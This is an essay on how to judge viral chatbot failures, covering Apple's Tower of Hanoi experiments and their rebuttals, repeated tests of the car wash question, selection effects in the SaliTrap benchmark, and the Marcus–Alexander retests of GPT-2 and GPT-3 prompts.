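The most famous AI failures of 2025 came from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper that six Apple researchers published in June. The *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* both covered it. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon Willison compared it to a more thorough version of the trick questions people use to expose chatbots.

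Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In River Crossing, the player ferries actors and their agents over a river in a small boat without leaving an actor unprotected among rival agents. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

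With reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at Hanoi with five disks. Reasoning models' accuracy began to drop at seven or eight disks and soon fell to about zero. In River Crossing, most models failed from three pairs upwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Putting the solution method in the prompt for Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help. On the hardest puzzles, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. The researchers suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

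Lawsen (2025) replied on June 10 with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek and colleagues note that the reply began as a joke but identified some legitimate flaws. One indisputable flaw is that the River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and the models scored zero for not solving them.

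Lawsen's point about output limits is only partly right. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. Eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen conceded that the breakdown came well before the limit and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short, as when one wrote that it would "avoid making this too long". But in the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early might explain a missing ending, but not an illegal move.

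Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. In a small number of trials, nearly all the answers were right, which shows the models can produce the method. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data and so reveal little about reasoning. They dropped the Hanoi tests above 12 disks and the River Crossing tests with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion.

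Retests gave different results for River Crossing and Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It solved the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which most of the models Apple tested had failed, and even the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. On Hanoi it still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts the limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 at roughly seven or eight disks. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), every model solved the two easiest levels of Hanoi, and only Gemini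 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth.

### A cliff made of small errors

Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.73% of the time, however large the puzzle is.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% |

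A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. It would predict about the same number of correct moves with ten disks as with 12, but Claude 3.7 got past move 100 with ten and went wrong before move 50 with 12. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data badly. In their account, small inaccuracies inside the network add up as the text grows longer, until the model produces a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks, including Hanoi, over 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely in one case. They offer this account as an alternative to Apple's "collapse". It may also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since a model that knows the method can still make mistakes while carrying it out.

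Meyerson and colleagues used the same idea to solve a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without an error. They asked a model for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt, and repeated the question until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead selects the wrong move about once in 96 million. The system would then have about a 99% chance of solving a 20-disk puzzle, whereas a single run with 99% accuracy per move would usually fail within a few hundred moves. Small models without a reasoning mode were good enough. The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, so the result is about carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

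Apple's experiments therefore refuted the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 could reliably follow a long procedure in one pass. They didn't show that those models couldn't reason, because many small slips would produce the same curve. They also didn't show that the models reason unlike people, because the simulator compared them with the puzzle's rules, not human players.

### From one model to a whole approach

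To conclude from a failure that an approach can't succeed, one must show that the failure would remain however far people developed the approach. Dziri and colleagues tried to show this in 2023, arguing that the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can't compute functions built up from many simpler ones. Raju and Netrapalli reply that writing out intermediate steps provably extends what such a network can compute. Meyerson and colleagues' system shows a further gap in such arguments, because a limit on one long run of a model needn't limit a system made of many short runs.

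Pinker doubted that larger models would stop blundering, since he thought they lacked a model of the world. But his case against general intelligence didn't depend on blunders, because he considered the concept itself meaningless and said that even a model free of these mistakes wouldn't be approaching it. Aaronson replied that the engineering question would become much clearer by the end of the decade, and listed original mathematical proofs among the things to watch for.

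In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof the following month, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). In September, ChatGPT's voice mode, running an older model, had insisted that "seventeen" has three e's. That miscount would have been a very poor guide to what OpenAI's best systems could do.

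## How often does the model fail when the question is asked again?

On February 15, 2026, someone posting as Kévin on the social network Mastodon shared four chatbots' answers to a question. The user wants to wash a car at the nearest car wash, 50 meters away, and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" All four chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, identifies them as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site. It spread to TikTok at about the same time, and people began changing the distance. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* used 40 meters.

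People arguing about the question soon focused on how often models got it wrong. A post in the forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 16, 2026* (2026) relayed two comments about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that could both be true, one saying that it could be tricked and the other that it was right more than half the time.

Kévin's post was better evidence than most viral failures because it reported wrong answers from four systems. If each system got this question wrong only 5% of the time, the chance of all four getting it wrong would be one in 160,000. Unless Kévin had asked many times and kept the worst answers, the question was clearly hard for chatbots in general. But readers of the post couldn't tell how many other questions Kévin, or anyone else, had tried before finding this one.

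Selection can therefore happen among the answers to one question or among the questions themselves. Asking the same question again and counting every answer corrects for the selection of answers, but not for the selection of questions.

### From one run to eleven

Within days, Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, repeated the test on a larger scale. It put the question to 53 models with no other instructions (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. In a single run per model, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk".

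Unlike a screenshot, this count includes the right answers. But it gives a small or outdated model on Opper's list the same weight as one that millions of people use. The share of models that fail also depends on which models are listed. In *The Carwash Test*, a newsletter's repeated trial of a similar question, about half of nine systems failed.

Opper then asked every model the question ten more times, starting afresh each time. Five models were right every time, 15 sometimes, and 33 never. Some had performed quite differently on the single run.

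| Model | Single run | Correct answers in ten more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | drive | 10 |
| GPT-5 | drive | 7 |
| Sonar | drive | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | walk | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | walk | 0 |

GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, got its first answer wrong but was right in most later runs, so a critic who posted only the first answer would have made it look worse than it was. Sonar, made by the search company Perplexity, got its first answer right, and an admirer who posted only that answer would also have misled people. Its reasoning was absurd, because it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Sonar made the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

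When asked ten times each, the models gave 106 correct answers in 530 runs, or 20%, almost the same as the 21% on the single run. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with repetition, because only five of the 11 models that passed once went on to pass ten times, but passing ten times out of ten is harder than passing once. The 11 models that had passed were right 75% of the time when asked again, and the 42 that had failed were right 6% of the time. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look less extreme when measured again, even though they haven't changed.

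Ten runs are also too few to show that a model always or never answers correctly. A model that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of a perfect score over ten runs, so some of the five models described on Opper's page as the only reliable ones may fail now and then. A model that answers "drive" a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of missing ten times in a row, so a few of the 33 models that scored zero may be like this. Sonar could evidently answer "drive", since it had done so once.

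Wunderlich also asks how models that fail such an easy question can handle real business tasks. Opper sells tools for giving models better context, which it presents as a remedy, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It tested 53 models on one question and did not measure how often they fail on invoices or customer emails.

### What people answered

Many people responded to the viral question by saying that humans would get it wrong too. Opper asked Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, to put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a much higher share, and the page's introduction says that any human instinctively knows the answer.

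If 28.5% of people choose "walk", a model that always chooses it is only 3.5 times as likely to give that answer as a person picked at random. A screenshot of one "walk" is therefore limited evidence of a difference between machines and people, and someone who didn't know its source would have weak grounds for calling it a machine's mistake.

The survey probably understates what people can do. Respondents chose between two buttons and had little reason to think carefully, and some may have assumed that nobody would ask such a question unless the car was already there. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained raters judging questions with a similar hidden catch took it into account 96.5% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

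Wunderlich compares GPT-5's seven out of ten with the human 71.5% and calls them about equally reliable. But GPT-5's score comes from asking one system repeatedly, while the human score comes from asking many people once each. The survey would have given the same result if 71.5% of people always said "drive" and the rest always said "walk". A customer who relies on one adviser would want to know how often that adviser changes the answer, which the survey didn't measure.

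### The same question at other distances

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and see the probability of every possible next token, so researchers can read the chance of each answer directly without counting repeated runs. Li and colleagues gave seven of these models the car wash question with the distance set at 100 meters, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at the point where the model had to answer.

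Six of the seven models preferred "walk" under all six wordings that the researchers tried. On average, the weakest of these preferences was about 9 to 1 and the strongest about a million to one. A screenshot of "walk" would look the same from the models with the weakest and strongest preferences, but someone who asked the first model ten times would probably get a correct answer, while someone could ask the second all their life without getting one.

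The researchers then tested the car wash question at 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers, and did the same with a coffee shop for comparison. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one. A car wash requires the car at any distance, so a model that fully accounted for this would favour driving equally strongly at all 14.

None of the seven behaved this way. Every model's preference for walking fell as the distance grew, following nearly the same S-shaped curve for the car wash as for the coffee shop. The car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, so the need for the car did affect the answer, but not enough to outweigh the short distance. The six failing models switched to "drive" at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

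The viral question used a distance at which this weakness shows. If Kévin had asked about a car wash 5 kilometers away, the six models would have said "drive", and he would have had no failure to post. The people who changed the distance to 40 or 100 meters stayed within the range where most models fail, so they confirmed the original result but did not test how far that range extends.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" under all six wordings, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It had little preference for walking to begin with, giving it a probability of about 71% even for a coffee shop 10 meters away. In Opper's test, the same model said "drive" only once in ten runs. Opper used a shorter distance and asked for written reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues scored the answer without any. Either difference might explain the gap, so even a carefully measured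 failure rate applies only to one way of asking.

### Instructions the user can't see

Most people use language models through products whose makers have already given the model instructions, known as a system prompt. Jo, an independent researcher, became interested in the car wash question because InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when the well-known chatbots answered "walk". Jo tested six sets of instructions on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each, with the car wash 100 meters away.

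With no instructions the model was wrong all 20 times, which matches its score of zero in Opper's ten runs. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Telling it that the user was at home, with the car parked in the driveway, produced six correct answers. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result before recommending anything, it was right 17 times. The stated task in those 17 runs was getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was getting the person there. With all the instructions combined, the model was right all 20 times.

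Jo (2026) began the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, when InterviewMate itself started to answer "walk". Its instructions had grown to more than 60 lines since it got the question right. Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs with the short instructions from the earlier study. When the same four steps were placed inside InterviewMate's full instructions, it was right in none of 20 runs with one user's profile and six of 20 with another's.

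Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before it has written any reasoning. The order matters because a language model builds on the text it has already produced. One response opened by recommending walking and then went through the four steps correctly, including the need to bring the car.

These are small studies of one question, and 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. The differences are far too large for that to matter. The same model answered correctly every time or never, depending on text that a user of the finished product wouldn't see. If someone had posted InterviewMate's "walk" as a failure of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the screenshot would have been real, but InterviewMate's instructions would have been largely to blame.

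Jo's work also shows how easily a count can go wrong. The first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive". Since the responses usually discussed both, it marked them all as ambiguous and reported a success rate of zero for every set of instructions. The program detected what each response recommended only after a rewrite.

### Beyond the famous question

To find out how common this kind of mistake is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In most of them, one choice is obviously attractive, for example because it is close or cheap, but an unstated requirement rules it out. A nearby copy shop, for instance, may be unable to certify a document. The researchers asked 14 models each question ten times. Where the requirement applied, the models were right 84% of the time on average.

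The models did much worse when the requirement was that an object be at the destination, as in the car wash question. Their average was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had failed all 31 times when Opper and Jo asked it the car wash question without instructions, answered 60% of the questions of this kind correctly. The viral question was thus harder for it than similar questions, which were harder than hidden requirements in general. People who generalise from the viral question to all practical advice are relying on the hardest of these cases.

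Right answers can also mislead. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving whatever the errand. To distinguish these two reasons, Li and colleagues used a second set, CORE-100, of 100 pairs of nearly identical questions. In each pair, a small edit reverses the right answer, such as replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. The researchers finalized the questions before testing any model, then asked each of ten models every question seven times.

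The ten models acted on requirements that were no longer there in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect score in Opper's test, never missed a requirement that applied but acted on one that was no longer there 18% of the time. A perfect score on trick questions can therefore come partly from a habit of choosing the cautious option.

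Mistakes like the car wash one were still common when the researchers collected these answers in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered such questions correctly 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average.

### A benchmark made of failures

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark called SaliTrap to test for the same weakness. Each of its 1,145 questions contains an impossible premise, surrounded by numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. For example, a user might ask for a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and refuse to make the plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the questions, and eight passed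 fewer than 30%.

These scores depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They tested each candidate on one of four strong models, in rotation. If that model failed and the question sounded natural, the question could go into the benchmark. If the model answered correctly, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better, and the process started again. When several versions of the same idea survived, the researchers favoured those that had caused the worst failures. Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. In their abstract, they report "substantial vulnerability across the tested models" without that qualification.

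As Bowman noted, any model scores zero on a test built from its own mistakes. Such a test can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A answers 950 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly and always fails the other 50. If a researcher keeps only those 50 as a benchmark, model A scores zero. Model B fails 100 of the 1,000 questions, twice as many, but only 20 of the 50 in the benchmark, so it scores 60%. Someone who saw only the benchmark would think that model A couldn't do the task and that model B was far better. Rerunning the benchmark would give the same result, because the error comes from the choice of questions.

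Wu and colleagues guarded against flukes by putting each chosen question through the process five more times and dropping it unless most of the results matched the original failure. If a model fails a question on one run in 20, the chance that it fails at least three out of five repeats is about 0.1%, so few accidental failures would have survived. SaliTrap is therefore much better evidence than a folder of screenshots because its failures are repeatable, but it still contains only failures.

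The researchers scored 12 models, including the four they used to pick the questions. That selection should put those four at a disadvantage, as it did model A. Yet two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came first and second, so they probably handle such questions better than most of the others. Opus 4.7 may also have had an advantage, since it rewrote questions and graded answers while the researchers were building the benchmark.

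Four models took both SaliTrap and CORE-100, whose questions the researchers chose without looking at any model's answers.

| Model | CORE-100, requirement applies | SaliTrap, trap avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 41.2% |

Selection is only one possible reason for the gap, because the tasks also differ. In CORE-100 a model picks one of two options, so a guess is right half the time. In SaliTrap it has to object to the request without any hint that an objection is possible. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best of the ten models on CORE-100's paired questions but tenth of 12 on SaliTrap, so a reader who saw only one of these benchmarks would judge it very differently depending on which one it was.

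SaliTrap is more useful for comparing the same questions under different conditions. Wu and colleagues retested cases where four of the models had mentioned the problem but made the plan anyway. When asked about the impossible premise without the request for a plan, the models gave a sound refusal more than 90% of the time. Some of those answers would have been right by chance on a second attempt, but probably not nine in ten. The models had the relevant knowledge and didn't apply it, which is the gap between competence and performance that Firestone described.

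### Which system gave the answer?

A failure rate belongs to a particular system, so anyone measuring it has to know which system answered. Husk's clip of ChatGPT miscounting the e's in "seventeen" showed the older GPT-Live-1, although the voice had named GPT-6 as the model. Ten failures by GPT-Live-1 would not be evidence of how often GPT-6 fails, and each one counted against GPT-6 would make the estimate less accurate.

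The clip shows only one try, even though the chatbot gives the wrong answer several times. Landymore describes it repeatedly spelling the word out, falling silent, and then repeating that the answer was three. Each reply depended on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own wrong answers, so one early mistake could produce all the later ones. To learn how often the mistake happens, Husk would have had to start a new conversation for each try, as Opper did.

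The clip also doesn't show how stubborn chatbots usually are, since a chatbot that gave in at the first objection would have made a much duller video. After each wrong answer to the car wash question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself 19 times out of 20. Jo's question points to the mistake, though, so it is an easier test than Husk's objections.

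The same confusion affected the car wash question. The newsletter post *The Car Wash Test* notes that a YouTuber had demonstrated the failure in a phone app's voice mode. Others defended the models by saying critics were using weak free versions. Opper's results only partly answer this defense, because Opper queried the models directly and without a system prompt. GPT-5.2's score of zero in that test doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed in February 2026, since ChatGPT came with OpenAI's own instructions and settings.

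In Opper's results, newer or more expensive models weren't always more reliable. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's lightest models, was right all ten times, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Without a paired question, nobody can tell whether Flash Lite took the car into account or just tended to recommend driving.

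### Correcting the car wash screenshots

One model might answer "walk" 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. If someone asks once and reports the answer whatever it is, a "walk" is 19 times as likely with the first model as with the second. If a hundred people ask and one of them posts a "walk", the post is about equally likely with either model, because even the better one would almost certainly have produced a "walk" for someone. Ten new conversations that all end in "walk" are trillions of times as likely with the first model. Ten reruns of a question this short take little time, and they distinguish the two models far better than thousands of shared screenshots.

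For the 33 models that scored zero in Opper's ten reruns, the screenshots were representative. Almost anyone who asked them the question as Opper did would have received the same bad advice, so it matters little how many people tried before somebody posted an example. The failures show a repeatable weakness at short distances, and Li and colleagues show that it extends to other errands that require bringing something along.

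For models in the middle, a screenshot shows one of the two answers that users regularly got. GPT-5 was wrong three times out of ten, and at that rate there is an 83% chance that at least one of five users will get a wrong answer. A critic and an admirer could both post real examples. The failure rate matters most for these models, because someone who tries one once and gets a good answer may trust it too much. Asking two or three times in separate conversations would often reveal the problem, because the answers would differ.

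Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3 models had perfect scores in Opper's test, yet the post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 16, 2026* mentions a notable number of recorded cases in which they answered "walk". Both reports can be true, because thousands of people were asking, in different apps and with different wordings, and a model that fails once in a hundred tries would give them dozens of failures to share. A screenshot of one of these failures shows that the mistake is possible, but it is little reason to think less of the model.

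None of these results measures how often a model goes wrong on the questions people normally ask. Most people who asked a chatbot the car wash question in February 2026 already knew the answer and were testing the chatbot. Opper's 20% is the success rate on that one question, and Li and colleagues measured their 84% on questions they wrote to contain a hidden catch. Measuring an everyday failure rate would require checking the answers in a random sample of real conversations, including the ordinary ones that nobody would post.

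## Do the failures survive in later models?

Companies replace their models every few months, so a measured failure rate soon goes out of date. The best-documented retests began with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in January 2020 published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, then OpenAI's language model, had failed. Asked to complete a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis published a similar list for its successor, GPT-3, in *MIT Technology Review*. One prompt described a person pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

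In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reports that in June 2022 he put most of the old prompts to the newest version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got five clearly right and two clearly wrong, and Alexander thought the other two could go either way. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer one got four right and half a point for a fifth, a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court. Alexander gave the half point because the output presented this as a bad idea but suggested that the court might excuse it.

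Alexander also thought Marcus had marked some answers too harshly. The new model's answer, like GPT-2's, was that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, and Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English. When he asked for the person's most likely first language, the model's answer was English.

He described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks that it fails, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones. He said each example lasted a year or two. He added that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because a model could get every published example right and still lack something that people have.

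In 2023 a forum user gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported that it got every one right. The user had first told the model to keep its answers under about 50 words. Rewording a couple of the prompts made no difference.

### The bet on pictures

Alexander's post grew out of an argument about image generators. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". A reader named Vitor thought they reflected a fundamental limitation of these systems, and the two bet $100 on the question.

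Alexander and his opponent set the terms of their bet in June 2022. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best available model five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports the scores over the three years, starting from zero out of five. In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet, but professional image raters at the company Surge gave it only one out of five, and he withdrew the claim. In January 2024 the raters gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Alexander himself gave a Google model three in December 2024, and on June 1, 2025, ChatGPT got all five right on the first try. Gwern, the writer the two had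 named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

Alexander was right about the direction of progress in image generators, but what he expected within a few months took at least a year and a half. The ten-image rule also tested capability more than reliability, because a model that draws a scene correctly only 7% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. The 2025 model didn't need the extra attempts, so its result is stronger than the bet required.

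The two men chose the prompts three years before the model drew the images, so neither could pick examples to suit the result. Most retests of viral failures lack this protection. Alexander also tried a harder prompt in 2025, for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. ChatGPT still couldn't get it quite right.

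### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered Alexander's first post a day later. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he agreed that any given example had become more likely to get a right answer, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he said that no model had solved any of the general problems he and Davis had identified, which covered biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and avoiding non sequiturs. In his view, larger models had more text to imitate but still had no model of the world, so they remained easy to break.

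Soon after people discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some tests, Marcus asked Davis to look into it. Davis made the method fail on his first try by asking when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. A failure on the first try is strong evidence, but Marcus and Davis had used the question before, so Davis didn't choose it blindly.

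Davis collected more new failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He told readers more about how he chose them than most people who post screenshots do. He described them as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and disclosed that he had left out about ten right answers to one of the stories.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4 when it came out, he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he agreed that they would. The bet could hardly have tested their disagreement. If two experienced critics try 300 prompts in a day, they will find about 30 failures in a model that gets 10% of them wrong and about six in one that gets 2% wrong, and six is enough for an article. Marcus allowed that there might be fewer howlers per attempt and that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs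 instead of one. Both would be signs of substantial improvement, so new failures can be easy to find even while the failure rate keeps falling.

The two disagreed about whether AI would need a fundamentally new approach. Marcus had concluded that it was time to consider one, because GPT-2 still failed despite the enormous resources behind it. Alexander objected that each model made fewer mistakes than the last, and he saw no reason to think that improvement would stop just short of human ability. He added that GPT-3 was perhaps a thousand times smaller than the human brain, though he called his own estimate irresponsible. He also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and he asked whether she had a model of the world.

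Alexander estimated a 60% chance that human-level AI would need a further shift in approach. Marcus put it at 90% in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), and called the failures "evidence (not proof)". These estimates are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 would move someone from 60% to 90%.

Marcus also named a task he expected a much larger model to fail, after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson urged him to. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was just a bigger GPT-3 and could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. A prediction like this is more useful than a list of past failures because nobody can cherry-pick the mistakes of a model that doesn't exist yet.

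### The answers that Alexander didn't retest

Alexander retested only prompts that the old model had gotten wrong. As Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, this meant he "could only detect improvement, not deterioration". A model that fixed ten old mistakes but made ten new ones would have looked much better in his test.

The two critics could check because they had kept a full log. Marcus and Davis (2020) had posted it as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, alongside their magazine article. OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had it, ran the 157 tests for them, using about 80 prompts. He ran most prompts twice, once with randomness turned off, so that GPT-3 always produced its most probable continuation, and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis marked 71 answers as successes,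 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

They warned readers that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt that the game answered sensibly, without recording how many.

In June 2022 Davis and Marcus ran 80 of the prompts through the same newer GPT-3 that Alexander had praised. It succeeded on 40, failed on 32 and gave flawed answers to eight. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. They did find that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, wandered off the subject less and made subtler errors.

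They marked strictly. In a story about eating cold tomato soup without a spoon, one answer suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, and they failed it for adding that a fork would also do. They may also have marked more strictly than in 2020, when they didn't count GPT-3's habit of repeating the prompt against it. In 2022, a serious fault of style was enough to keep an answer from counting as a success.

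Davis and Marcus reran six prompts that Alexander had also rerun. Alexander had scored the answers 4.5 out of six, while Davis and Marcus marked three as successes, one as flawed and two as failures. The scores differed on two prompts. The model gave Alexander a sensible continuation of the grape juice story, but it gave Davis and Marcus one that predicted a nasty taste. Both sides got almost the same answer about the bathing suit, but Davis and Marcus graded it as a failure because their version suggested that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather.

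Their example of deterioration is a puzzle in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 answered seven in 2020 and five in 2022. But the 2022 answer has the same weakness as Alexander's successes. It came from a single run with some randomness, and a model that usually solves the puzzle will sometimes get it wrong.

Opper's car wash test is much better evidence that models can get worse. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, and its successor, GPT-5.2, was wrong in all ten. If GPT-5.2 had still had a 70% chance of being right each time, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about six in a million.

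### An unchanged model that seems to improve

Retesting only past failures can also make an unchanged model look better. Suppose a model fails each of 100 questions 10% of the time. On the first run, it fails about ten. If someone reruns only those ten, it fails about one, which looks as if 90% of the failures had been fixed. But it would also fail about nine of the other 90 if they were rerun, so the total would still be about ten. This is regression to the mean, as in Opper's reruns of the car wash question.

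The size of the illusion depends on how consistent the failures are. Suppose instead that the model always fails five of the questions, has a 10% chance of failing each of another 50, and never fails the other 45. The first run again produces about ten failures. Rerunning those ten questions produces about 5.5 failures on average, so about 45% of the original failures appear to be fixed. If every failure were completely consistent, there would be no illusion.

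GPT-3's failures in 2020 were inconsistent, as Marcus and Davis's log shows. Of the first 21 prompts that Summers-Stay ran with randomness both on and off, counting a prompt he reran after a typo only once, GPT-3 failed 13 outright with randomness on, but got seven of those right with it off. It failed seven with randomness off and got one of those right with it on. So eight of the 20 failures, or 40%, became successes at the other setting. GPT-3 did better overall with randomness off, so the changes weren't all luck, but they happened without anyone training a new model.

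Two of Alexander's four clear successes fall into this group. In 2020 GPT-3 stirred lemonade with a cigarette and drifted into a passage about a cremation association, and it tried to get a wide table through a doorway by sawing off the top half of the door. In the log, GPT-3 also continued both prompts sensibly at the other setting. Each viral failure came from one of two runs, so rerunning the original model might well have "fixed" them too.

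The framing of a prompt can have the same effect as a new setting. In the forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, the writer gave GPT-3 prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests, framed as an interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was introduced as a very smart man who answers correctly. GPT-3 handled all the prompts tried by the time of the post.

Luck isn't a plausible explanation for the GPT-4 retest. If each of the 15 old failures had a 40% chance of coming out right without any real improvement, as in the sample from the log, the chance of all 15 coming out right would be about one in a million. However, GPT-4 may have seen the prompts in training, since they had been public for more than two years by then.

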